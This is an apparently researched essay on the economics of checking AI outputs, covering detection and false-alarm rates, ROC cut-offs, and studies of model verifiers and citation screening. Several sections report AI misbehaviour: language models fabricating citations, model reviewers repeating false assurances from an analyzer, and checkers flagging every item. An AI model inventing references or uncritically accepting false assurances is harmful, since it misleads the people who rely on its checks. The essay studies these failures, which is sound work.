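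Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, give an unusually clear example, because they can prove what their tests miss. An optimization model specifies a goal, such as minimizing cost, and the constraints a plan must satisfy. A solver then finds the best plan. Language models can write optimization models from a plain-language description, but an optimization model with a mistake often runs normally and solves the wrong problem.

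The tests change a number in the problem and run the solver again. For example, a larger budget can't make the best plan worse, so if it does, the model must be wrong. The tests don't require anyone to know the right plan. They flagged none of 326 correct models. A rival method, which flags a model if an extreme change to a number has too little effect, flagged 55% of them. A company with plenty of spare trucks can lose some without any change to its best plan, and the rival method treats that as a sign of error.

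Li and Hai then planted single errors in the correct models and ran the tests with and without a reference description of how the model should be structured. Someone using the tests in practice usually wouldn't have that description.

| Planted error | Detected with a reference | Detected without one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing instead of minimizing, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Constraint in the wrong direction | 73.3% | 49.6% |
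| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |

Without a reference, the tests have to take the list of constraints from the model itself, so they can't detect a constraint that the model left out. A number that is ten times too large is also hard to detect, because increasing it still moves the result in the right direction. Li and Hai prove that, without a reference, none of their tests that vary one number at a time can catch this error. The tests that do catch it swap all the numbers belonging to two interchangeable items and check that the result stays the same.

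Some undetectable changes are harmless. For instance, doubling every term in the objective doesn't change which plan is best. But a missing constraint can make the plan impossible to carry out.

Without a reference, the tests detect about 29% of planted errors of the five main kinds. A pass therefore multiplies the overall odds of such an error by about 0.71 but leaves the odds of a missing constraint unchanged. Missing constraints make up 25% of these errors before the tests and 36% of those that pass. The researchers chose how many errors of each kind to plant, so the shares in real use would differ, but they would shift in the same direction.

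The guarantee against false alarms also depends on the tests having the correct meaning of each number in the problem, such as whether it is a cost or a limit. When a language model inferred these meanings from the text, the tests flagged 155 of 562 optimization models that had the right optimal value. About 23% of the flagged models had real defects. The others were flagged because the language model had misread what the numbers meant.

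Even comparing a model's optimal value with an answer key can miss errors. Of 5,545 models with planted errors, 1,321 still produced the correct optimal value and would pass this check. Li and Hai's tests, when they had a reference, caught 40% of those 1,321.

### The price of acting on a pass

Now suppose that a pass encourages the user to rely on an answer for something more important, so that an escaped error wastes L′ minutes instead of 100. Since 3% of all answers are escaped errors, every extra minute of loss takes 0.03 minutes off the check's net value of 3.85. Nothing is left when

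L′ = L + V/(q(1 − d)) = 100 + 3.85/0.03 ≈ 228

If an escaped error now wastes more than about 228 minutes, the user would have been better off with no check and the original, less important use. (The previous section found the same figure for when redoing everything beats checking. They match because using everything unchecked and redoing everything both take 10 minutes per answer here.)

A smaller mistake of this kind is enough to make a weak check harmful. With everything else the same, a check with a 40% detection rate does net harm once L′ exceeds 119 minutes, compared with 665 minutes for a check with a 90% detection rate.

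This calculation leaves out any benefit from the riskier use. Because 28.5 correct answers pass for every wrong one, raising the stakes is worthwhile if the extra loss from a wrong answer is less than 28.5 times the extra gain from a correct one. Suppose that putting an answer in a contract instead of an internal note saves 5 more minutes if the answer is correct, but wastes 400 minutes instead of 100 if it is wrong. The extra loss of 300 minutes is more than the roughly 142 minutes that a 5-minute gain could justify, so using the answer in the contract isn't worthwhile.

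Per 1,000 answers, the user who does this anyway saves 4,275 minutes on the correct answers that pass and loses an extra 9,000 minutes on the wrong ones. The net loss is 4.7 minutes per answer, which is more than the 3.85 minutes the check had saved.

A pass can also displace another safeguard. Suppose that a colleague would otherwise have checked every answer, taking three minutes each, detecting 90% of the wrong ones and flagging 5% of the correct ones. The colleague's check would be worth

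0.1 × 0.9 × 90 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 − 3 = 4.65

minutes per answer. If the user runs the two-minute check and no longer asks the colleague, they get only 3.85. The loss is 0.8 minutes per answer, and the number of escaped errors rises from 10 to 30 per thousand.

If the colleague's check took more than 3.8 minutes, the quicker check would be the better choice, even though it lets through three times as many errors. The quicker check does harm only if it replaces a safeguard with a higher net value than its own.

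### Why free information should never hurt, and why it can

There is a strong argument that false reassurance should not make checking harmful on average. After a pass, the user can still do whatever they would have done without the check, such as keeping the answer in the internal note or asking the colleague. If they change their plan only when the result makes another action better, a two-minute check can make them worse off by at most two minutes on average.

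The mathematics behind this dates from the early 1950s, when David Blackwell compared sources of information by how useful they are for decisions. For any fixed action, the expected payoff is a straight line in the probability that the answer is wrong. A user who always picks the best action gets the highest line at each probability, and these highest points form a curve that never bends downward. Information moves the probability up or down but leaves its average the same, so it can't lower the user's expected payoff.

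The failed premise is that the user reads the result correctly. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, compares people who change their beliefs too little with people who change them too much. Someone who underreacts, and so ends up between the old belief and the correct new one, may miss a good opportunity but can't do worse on average than with no information. For someone who overreacts, there is always some decision in which information does harm, and the harm has no upper limit.

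Whitmeyer illustrates this with a gamble that wins 20 or loses 30, so it is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 60%. The chance starts at 50%, and a favorable signal should raise it to about 56%. Someone who reads the signal correctly still refuses, but someone who overreacts and believes the chance is now 62.5% accepts and loses almost 2 on average. Without the signal, both would have refused and lost nothing.

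Treating a pass as proof is an overreaction of this kind. In the running example, a pass should lower the user's estimate of the chance of an error from 10% to 3.4%, but the user acts as if the chance were zero. The user then sees a gain of 5 minutes on the contract and no risk. A user who doesn't know how good a check is should therefore lean toward discounting its passes. This may waste some of a good check's value. Whitmeyer shows that someone who underreacts to information can do worse with more of it than with less, though never worse than with none.

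The argument also assumes that whoever makes the decision bears its consequences. As in Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, a worker can interpret all the information correctly and still make a choice that is bad for the employer. A worker who stops asking a colleague for help after a pass may save their own time but leave the employer with more errors.

### Evidence that reassurance changes behavior

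The most direct evidence about people judging AI answers comes from Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026). They recruited 162 people in the US online and randomly split them into three groups of 54. Each person judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had a model write plausible but incorrect ones.

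One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the last read an explanation from a language model. The researchers told this last group that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong. But they had prompted that model to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected to wrong ones. The model therefore passed many answers without really checking them.

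The study reports how often people judged correctly and how often they accepted an answer. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, these two figures imply the following rates:

| What people saw | Mean time for a correct judgment | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% | 11% |
| Matching paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% | 9% |
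| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% | 21% |

People given explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers, and the answers they accepted were about twice as likely to be wrong as those accepted in the other groups. But they also rarely rejected correct answers, so overall accuracy differed little between the groups. It was 86% with the full article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with explanations, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

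Explanations were quick to use, but the time they saved doesn't make up for the missed errors. If the same rates and times applied to the running example, checking an answer would be worth about 5.3 minutes with the matching paragraphs, 5.1 with the full article and 3.1 with the explanations.

People who read explanations also put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. They rated it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people who read the full article and 4.3 among those who read the paragraphs. All three groups had seen the same share of wrong answers and were about equally confident in their own judgments.

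The study is good evidence that an explanation defending an answer can make people accept more errors. It is weaker evidence that people skip a better check once an answer has passed a less reliable one, because the group with explanations couldn't open the article. They may have stopped at the explanation because they felt no need to look further or because they had nothing else to look at. The stakes were also fixed, and the participants were members of the public with little reason to care about the result, so professionals might behave differently.

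*Safety Nudges* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people do less of their own checking when they have a tool. It studied a tool that warns chatbot users about possible problems in the responses they are reading. Participants reported verifying responses less often while the tool was active. After the study, 26 people said they now verified more than before when using chatbots without the tool, 17 said about the same, and two said less. People may have left some of the checking to the tool while they had it. But these are self-reports, and some participants also said the tool had led them to consult other sources, so the evidence is mixed.

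Researchers have studied this question for longer in medicine, and their results are a reason for caution about the behavioral claim. *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?* (Cooper, Harvie and French, 2017) reviewed nine studies that compared people who had received a negative screening result with people who hadn't been screened. If people took a negative result as a "certificate of health", the screened group should have felt safer or taken less care of themselves. Across 55 measures of perceived risk, worry, self-rated health and habits such as smoking and diet, the differences were mostly small, and few were statistically significant. The reviewers concluded that false reassurance shouldn't count as a significant harm of screening, although they also found that the studies had a high risk of bias and often used invalid measures of behavior.

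Another review, *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’*, cites contrary evidence from research on women who had a negative mammogram and later developed breast cancer before their next screening. The women said the earlier reassurance was part of the reason they had delayed seeking help.

Both findings could be true. A negative result might have little effect on most people's diet or smoking but still lead a few people to ignore a symptom, possibly including those whose test missed something. The first review didn't measure delays in seeking help. But people explaining a late diagnosis may give too much weight to an earlier test result, and their accounts can't show how often reassurance causes delay.

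The clearest evidence of one safeguard weakening another comes from AI models checking code. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked 11 model configurations to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions. The models also received notes from an automatic code analyzer, some true and some made up by the researchers. The made-up notes were false assurances that the code contained a safety condition it lacked, or false alarms that a condition was missing when it was there.

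False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly and sometimes raised it. The models tended to look for and find whatever a note claimed was missing, but they often just repeated a note's claim that something was there.

One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it had accepted many false assurances that it could have refuted by checking them.

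Suppose the reviewer in the running example sees the check's results and responds like the worst-affected models. The reviewer's detection rate falls by 19 points on the 30 wrong answers per thousand that passed the check, so the reviewer misses almost six more errors. If catching each one would have saved 90 minutes, the loss averages about half a minute per answer checked. This is much less than the check is worth to a user with no other safeguard, but it could matter if a good reviewer was already catching most of the errors.

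The size of the effect varied between models, and a model that called almost every function vulnerable was hardly affected. Because the researchers chose when to give false assurances, the experiment shows how much harm a false assurance can do, but not how often real analyzers produce them.

Telling the models to treat the notes with suspicion didn't reliably help. The wording that worked best at first did much worse on new code. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show it which claims the code contradicted. On new code, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, without making it less accurate when the notes were true. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but that gain could be due to chance.

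## False alarms and how strict a check should be

In the running example so far, the check has flagged a fixed 70% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. But most checkers can be more or less strict. A person can send back every doubtful answer or only those with clear mistakes. Someone using a model judge can change its instructions or the score above which it flags an answer. A stricter check catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

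### The curve of operating points

Suppose a checker gives every answer a suspicion score and flags those above a cut-off. Wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones, but the scores overlap. Lowering the cut-off therefore flags more wrong answers and more correct ones, so d and f rise together. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* describes the same trade-off for family doctors deciding whom to refer for suspected cancer. A doctor who refers more readily catches more of the patients who need a referral, but also refers more who don't.

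Each cut-off gives one operating point, a pair of values for d and f. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points, with f on the horizontal axis and d on the vertical. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the checker passes everything, to the top right, where it flags everything. A checker that flags at random has a curve along the diagonal between these corners, which *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12* calls "the line of chance". The curve of a better checker lies further above that line.

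The table shows four points on a curve that passes through the check in the running example. The curve assumes the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The last three columns give the minutes saved per answer, compared with using every answer unchecked, before subtracting the two minutes the check takes.

| Strictness | d | f | Value at q = 2% | Value at q = 10% | Value at q = 30% |
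|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 61.9% | 3.1% | 0.81 | 5.29 | 16.50 |
| Running example | 70.0% | 5.0% | 0.77 | 5.85 | 18.55 |
| Strict | 86.1% | 13.9% | 0.19 | 6.50 | 22.27 |
| Very strict | 95.6% | 32.2% | −1.43 | 5.71 | 23.56 |

The lenient setting is best when 2% of answers are wrong, and the very strict one when 30% are. At 10%, the check in the running example is slightly too lenient. Making it stricter would save another 0.65 minutes per answer, even though it would nearly triple the false alarms.

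### Finding the best point

Making a check slightly stricter raises the detection rate by Δd and the false-alarm rate by Δf. The extra detections save q(L − r)Δd minutes per answer, and the extra false alarms waste (1 − q)rΔf. Being stricter is therefore worthwhile as long as

Δd/Δf > (1 − q)r / (q(L − r))

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. The curve is steep at the lenient end, where the checker flags only the most suspicious answers, and flattens as the checker starts to flag answers that look nearly normal. The best operating point is where the slope equals the right-hand side. With the costs in the running example, the right-hand side is 5.4 at q = 2%, 1 at q = 10% and 0.26 at q = 30%.

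At an error rate of 2%, then, a stricter check is worthwhile only if it raises the detection rate by at least 5.4 percentage points for each point it adds to the false-alarm rate, f. There are 49 correct answers for every wrong one, so a small rise in f produces many false alarms, and the check should be less strict when errors are rarer.

The same rule applies to single answers. As in the second section, an answer is worth handling if its chance of being wrong is above r/L, or 10%. This threshold is the same whatever the error rate, but reaching it takes stronger evidence when errors are rarer. If 2% of answers are wrong, the evidence has to multiply the odds of an error by 5.4, from 1:49 to 1:9. If 10% are wrong, any sign that makes an error more likely than usual is enough.

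Medical researchers choose cut-offs in the same way. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applies a rule it credits to Metz to a liver stiffness test. Under this rule, the best slope is the harm of treating someone who doesn't need it, divided by the benefit of treating someone who does, multiplied by (1 − q)/q.

A common shortcut is to choose the cut-off that maximizes d − f, which is known as Peirce's measure or, in medical research, Youden's index. This cut-off is best only when the required slope is 1, which means q = r/L. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* argues that using the index assumes a ratio between the costs of the two mistakes, and that this ratio changes with how common the disease is. It recommends stating the costs instead.

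The strictness of a check also affects when it is worth using. With the original setting, the user is better off redoing everything once the error rate passes 20.5%. At an error rate of 30%, checking takes 13.5 minutes per answer and redoing everything takes 10. With the very strict setting, checking takes 8.4 minutes, including the two minutes for the check itself. Judging the check only by its original setting would therefore lead the user to check too little, which is the undertesting bias that Mungan describes in medicine.

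A check can be too strict to be useful, because a checker that flags everything adds expense and still leaves all the work to be redone. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) studied model verifiers that review an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. When false rejections were penalized lightly enough, verifiers that reviewed long stretches of actions scored best. But in five of six settings they beat a policy of rejecting everything, which needs no verifier, by at most 0.03 on a scale where catching every error with no false rejections scores 1.

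### Ability and readiness to flag

A checker with many false alarms may be bad at telling wrong answers from correct ones, or it may just flag too readily. Signal detection theory measures these separately. The checker's ability is called d′ ("d prime", not to be confused with the detection rate d). It is the distance between the average scores of wrong and correct answers, in units of their spread. The criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas, which in the notation used here are

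d′ = z(d) − z(f)

criterion = −½(z(d) + z(f))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. The check in the running example has d′ = 0.52 + 1.64 = 2.17 and a criterion of 0.56. A positive criterion means the checker is biased against flagging. All four rows of the table above have the same d′, while the criterion falls from 0.78 to −0.62.

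Fixing a low d′ requires a better checker or better evidence, whereas a badly placed criterion can be fixed just by changing the cut-off or the instructions. Accuracy reflects both d′ and the criterion without separating them. The area under the ROC curve, another common summary, describes the whole curve but leaves out where on it the checker operates. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models with the same area can have very different criteria and need different fixes.

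In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read a model's explanation missed more errors than those with the full article, but they also raised fewer false alarms. With explanations, the implied d′ is about 1.8 and the criterion is about 1.1. With the article, they are about 2.0 and 0.3. The explanations seem to have made people much less ready to reject an answer, but only slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. These figures are rough because they come from group averages and a false-alarm rate of only about 2%.

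### Screening for fabricated citations

False alarms matter a lot when errors are rare, as in screening papers for references that language models invented. The company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. Some conferences now screen submissions automatically. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that could be used for this screening.

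The benchmark contains 2,526 bibliography entries. Most of the valid ones come from machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the false ones by altering real entries, for example by swapping the authors or changing a word or two of the title. Language models invented others, and some came from published papers. The benchmark covers 14 kinds of false entry and tests only whether the reference itself is right, not whether the cited paper supports the claim it is cited for.

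The main results come from 1,119 entries, 606 of them false. The researchers tested 12 language models that had no tools, and a simple program that looks up each entry's digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent identifier that many publications have. The table shows seven of these 13 checkers. The last column is calculated as if 2% of entries were false.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision of flags at q = 2% |
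|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |

False-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 70%. In 1,000 entries with 20 false ones, GPT-5.1 would find about 17 of the 20 and also flag about 403 valid entries. DeepSeek-V3.2 has one of the highest detection rates, but a flag from it raises the chance that an entry is false only from 2% to 2.6%. Precision depends on the ratio of the detection rate, d, to the false-alarm rate, f. The DOI lookup raises the fewest false alarms, but its flags are no more precise than those of several models because it also detects so few false entries.

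The true precision may be even lower. Kim and colleagues call a 2% rate of false entries realistic for a conference, but GPTZero's figure means that about 1.1% of papers contained a fabricated citation, and most references in those papers were presumably real. If 0.5% of entries are false, only 2.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags are right.

#### Why looking things up raised false alarms

In this study, giving a model access to databases increased false alarms as well as detection. When GPT-5.1 could make up to five lookups per entry, its detection rate rose from 84% to 97% and its false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%. Compared with its results without tools in May, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate rose from 78% to 99% and its false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 43%.

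The models tended to flag an entry as soon as one database returned no match. But no database covers everything, and a real paper is often missing from at least one. To isolate this effect, the researchers took language models out of the process. They searched for every title in three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv) and applied three rules to the same search results:

| Flag the entry if | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
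|---|---|---|
| Any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| No database has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

With the running example's figures and an error rate of 2%, none of these three settings of the checker saves any time, so changing the strictness isn't enough and the check needs better evidence. A title search can't catch a real paper listed with the wrong authors, because the title still matches. The researchers' own program, bibtex-updater, also compares authors, dates and other details with the records it finds. It detected 82% of false entries with a false-alarm rate of 5.1%.

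A failed search can also cause false alarms. Some databases limit how many requests they accept, and a checker that treats an error message as "no record found" will flag real papers whenever a database is unavailable.

#### A two-stage cascade

Kim and colleagues then used bibtex-updater as the first stage of a two-stage system, or cascade. It classified 882 of the 1,119 entries and sent the other 237 to a language model with database access. If the model couldn't classify an entry either, the cascade flagged it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the cascade detected 99.0% of false entries and flagged 3.7% of valid ones. It avoided the model's usual false alarms because the model never received the valid entries that the first stage had already confirmed.

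However, the researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, whose categories partly mirror the program's checks. They therefore treat the results as an upper bound and leave the program and the cascade out of their rankings.

The choice of valid entries also helped keep false alarms low. The researchers included a valid entry only if they could find its title in at least two databases, so an entry that the first stage couldn't find was probably false. Claude left 84 entries undecided, and flagging all of them didn't raise the false-alarm rate. But real bibliographies contain old books, theses and reports that databases often lack. When the researchers tried 152 valid biomedical references, the first stage left 71% undecided, and the cascade's false-alarm rate was 18.9%.

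The results also depend on what counts as a false citation. In four of the 14 kinds, the citation is to a real paper but gets details wrong, such as the conference. The cascade catches nearly all of these, but a conference looking only for invented papers would consider them false alarms. Counting them as false alarms changed the rank of 16 of the 20 systems compared, and bibtex-updater alone ranked above the cascade.

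### Choosing between two checkers

Gemini 2.5 Pro misses more than half of the false entries, and Claude Opus 4.7 raises three times as many false alarms. Suppose 2% of entries are false and handling a flag takes 10 minutes. Running either model costs about half a cent or less per entry, so we can ignore the cost of checking. If a false citation that gets through wastes 100 minutes, the value per entry is

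Gemini: 0.02 × 0.476 × 90 − 0.98 × 0.050 × 10 = 0.37 minutes

Claude: 0.02 × 0.906 × 90 − 0.98 × 0.154 × 10 = 0.12 minutes

If it wastes 1,000 minutes, Gemini is worth 8.9 minutes and Claude 16.4. Gemini is worth more only when the loss is below about 129 minutes. Its flags are more precise in both cases, so precision alone isn't enough to choose a checker.

A false alarm can do harm beyond the time it takes to investigate. Kim and colleagues note that flagging a paper means accusing a named author, and they advise against rejecting papers automatically. If each false alarm were counted as 20 minutes instead of 10, neither model would be worth using at a loss of 100 minutes.

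The comparison also depends on when each model was tested. Gemini's figures come from tests on May 5, 2026, and Claude's from September 2. In May, a model with the same name and instructions as the September one detected 75.2% of false entries with a false-alarm rate of 7.2%. With those rates, Claude would have been worth 0.65 minutes at a loss of 100 minutes, and it would have beaten Gemini at both losses. Its implied d′ rose only from 2.1 to 2.3 between the two dates, while its criterion moved from 0.4 to −0.1. The service under that name had mainly become more likely to flag entries, so a user who had chosen Claude in May would have needed to measure it again.

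### Checkers that flag everything

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) found more extreme cases. It asked fourteen models to decide whether a company's financial statements were consistent with one another, and gave them all the same checklist of accounting relationships to verify. The test used 43 unaltered sets of statements from large US companies and 62 sets with one changed number.

Seven of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set, so they detected all 62 errors but also raised false alarms on all 43 unaltered sets. Two more models flagged 41 of the 43 unaltered sets. In the running example, using a checker that flags everything would mean redoing every answer and wasting two minutes on each check.

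Bad arithmetic caused only a minority of the false alarms Panda examined. GPT-4.1 correctly added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged the total for current assets, $35.0 billion. The difference came from assets that the simplified statement didn't list. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the difference it found was real but harmless.

The checklist probably encouraged this, because it described totals as if the visible items were complete. Panda therefore warns against reading the results as a ranking of the models. The results also don't show that the seven models can't tell good statements from bad ones. The formula for d′ can't be used directly when d and f are both 100%, because z is then infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each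 total. The corrected d′ here is about 0.1, which would suggest almost no ability, but flagging everything would hide any ability the models have.

One model, Claude Sonnet 4, caught all 62 errors without a false alarm. Part of its success came from a flaw in the test, because some altered numbers had decimals that stood out among whole millions. When Panda rounded those numbers, the model caught 79% of the errors, still without false alarms. A rule-based program with 15 accounting checks caught about half of the errors and raised no false alarms. With 30 checks, it caught every error but also flagged every unaltered statement.

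### What changes a checker's strictness

A user can often change how strict a model is by changing its instructions. Kim and colleagues tried four versions of their prompt on 150 entries. With the standard version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 90.9% of false entries and flagged 12.1% of valid ones. With a version that encouraged the model to say when it was uncertain, it detected 66.7% and flagged 1.5%. These two figures exclude the 8.7% of entries on which it gave no verdict. Its d′ was about the same with both versions, at 2.5 and 2.6.

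The cautious version is better when errors are rare, as the slope rule predicts. With the figures from the running example, it is worth 1.05 minutes per entry at an error rate of 2%, compared with 0.45 for the standard version. At 10%, the standard version is worth 7.1 minutes and the cautious one 5.9. Changing the cut-off on the models' own confidence scores had much less effect, because most models used only a few different scores.

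A better prompt can't replace a more capable model, though. When the researchers used an automatic method to improve the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the false-alarm rate fell from 47% to 22%, but the detection rate also fell, from 87% to 75%. On the same entries, Claude Opus 4.7 with the standard prompt had a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 21%.

Strictness can also change without anyone intending it. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of valid entries from 2021 to 2023 but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, most of which were newer than its training data. It apparently treated unfamiliar papers as suspicious.

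*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing how an answer was produced changes how strictly a reviewer judges it. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, each with several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Every recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement. When a requirement was broken, the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied whether each customer review came with the name of its restaurant. They also varied the "procedural trace", a description of the steps the recommending assistant had supposedly taken. Every model judged each recommendation with no trace, a short summary, a detailed account of each check, and a detailed account that included a claim to have verified the requirement in question.

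The reviewing models caught at least 99% of the errors with every kind of trace, but the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed one. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while d′ stayed between about 2.2 and 2.7. That range is imprecise because d′ depends on the half-case correction and the sample size when a model catches every error.

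When the trace included a claim that the requirement had been verified, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% for qwen3-next-80b, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Claude Opus models. Qwen's confidence was about the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so it did not help identify false alarms.

The false-alarm rates above come from the trials in which the customer reviews didn't identify the restaurant. About 60% of the models' stated reasons for false alarms in those trials mentioned this omission. Labeling each review removed that complaint and cut Qwen's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%. But longer traces still increased the false-alarm rate in three of the five models, which often rejected a recommendation because no review confirmed one of the requirements.

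The detailed trace raised detection by 1.4 percentage points and false alarms by 21. Chen and colleagues calculate that this is worthwhile only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, assuming that half of the recommendations are wrong. In the running example, where 10% are wrong, the user would lose about 1.8 minutes per answer from the same change. A user with reviewers like these should leave the trace out or shorten it. The study can't show whether traces make subtler errors harder to notice, because the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always in view.

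Other context can make verifiers more lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that model verifiers flagged less readily after seeing an earlier round of auditing and repair.

People also become more lenient when errors are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that targets turn up in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* found that people missed more targets when targets were rare, mainly because their criterion for reporting one shifted. Their ability to detect targets changed very little by comparison.

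Such a shift is in the right direction, but it can go too far. In the second section's example, a checker's detection rate falls to 40% when only 5% of answers are wrong, and using it loses about 0.7 minutes per answer. That calculation kept the false-alarm rate at 5%. If the detection rate falls only because the criterion shifts, the false-alarm rate also falls, to 0.8%, and the loss is about 0.3 minutes. A checker with the same ability and the best criterion for that error rate would catch 77% of errors, flag about 8% of correct answers and save 0.7 minutes per answer.

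## How long to keep checking

So far, the check in the running example has taken two minutes and caught 70% of the errors. But someone reading an answer can stop after half a minute or keep going for ten, and the longer they look, the more errors they are likely to find. At some point, another minute of checking saves too little to justify the time.

### The exponential search law

The mathematics of this problem dates from the Second World War, when the US Navy had to decide how to use its planes and ships to look for submarines. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, explains the basic result using a person who scans an area by eye. The eyes jump from point to point and rest on each for a quarter to half a second. Suppose each glimpse has the same small chance g of revealing the target. The chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − g)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−ng), where exp(x) means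 e to the power x. In terms of time,

d(t) = 1 − exp(−t/κ)

Here t is the time spent checking, and κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If each glimpse lasts a third of a second and has a 1 in 360 chance of revealing the error, κ is two minutes.

The derivation holds only if the glimpses are independent, so that missing the target once doesn't make the next miss more likely. *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (Koopman, 1956) describes glimpses as "essentially independent trials". Morse reports that the law also roughly fits a search for a book in a large bookcase. If the books are in random order, people get through 100 to 200 a minute, including time spent looking closely at the wrong ones. At 150 a minute, finding one book among 300 takes two minutes on average.

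The table applies the law to the running example with κ = 2, leaving out false alarms for now. (A two-minute check then catches 63% of errors, slightly fewer than before.)

| Minutes of checking | Detection rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 answers | Errors caught in the last minute | Minutes saved per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 60.7 | 39.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 63% | 36.8 | 23.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 78% | 22.3 | 14.5 | 4.0 |
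| 4 | 86% | 13.5 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 92% | 8.2 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.7 | 0.4 | −1.1 |

Each minute of checking catches 39% of the remaining errors, so each catches fewer than the one before. Over 1,000 answers, a third minute per answer takes 1,000 minutes and catches 14.5 more errors. Each error caught saves 90 minutes, for a total of about 1,300. A fourth minute per answer would take another 1,000 minutes and save only about 790, so the user should stop after about three.

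### The stopping rule

The net value of checking for t minutes is q(L − r)(1 − exp(−t/κ)) − t. It rises until the next moment of checking saves exactly as much time as it takes, which happens at

t* = κ ln(q(L − r)/κ) = 2 ln 4.5 ≈ 3.0 minutes

The share of all answers that are escaped errors is then

q exp(−t*/κ) = κ/(L − r) = 2/90 ≈ 2.2%

The second formula doesn't contain the error rate q. If 20% of answers are wrong, the best check takes 4.4 minutes, and if 5% are wrong, it takes 1.6. In both cases, 2.2% of answers are errors that escape the check. The user stops when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute of checking, and that level of risk doesn't depend on the initial error rate. Lijo, who applies this model to AI in *Counting the Bandages*, concludes that a better AI makes the work faster but doesn't make the results more accurate. The results become more accurate only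 once the AI's error rate falls below 2.2%, when the user should stop checking altogether.

Making answers easier to check reduces escaped errors. If links to the sources halved κ to one minute, the best check would take 2.2 minutes instead of 3.0, and only 1.1% of answers would be escaped errors.

Checking is also worthwhile over a wider range of error rates when the user can choose how long to check. With κ = 2, a fixed two-minute check is the best option when between 3.5% and 18.6% of answers are wrong. If the user can adjust the time, the range is 2.2% to about 29%.

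Knowing where errors are likely to be also helps. Suppose an answer has two equally long parts, with an 8% chance of an error in one and 2% in the other. Dividing the time evenly takes 3.0 minutes, as before. Spending 2.0 minutes on the riskier part and 0.6 on the other is best, since it saves almost half a minute and lets through no more errors. A user with only one minute should spend all of it on the riskier part. Koopman (1957) developed the general theory of how to distribute search effort.

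False alarms shorten the best check if their rate rises with checking time. Suppose each minute of reading adds 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, so that it reaches 5% after two minutes. The best check then takes 2.6 minutes and lets through 2.7%.

### Other detection curves

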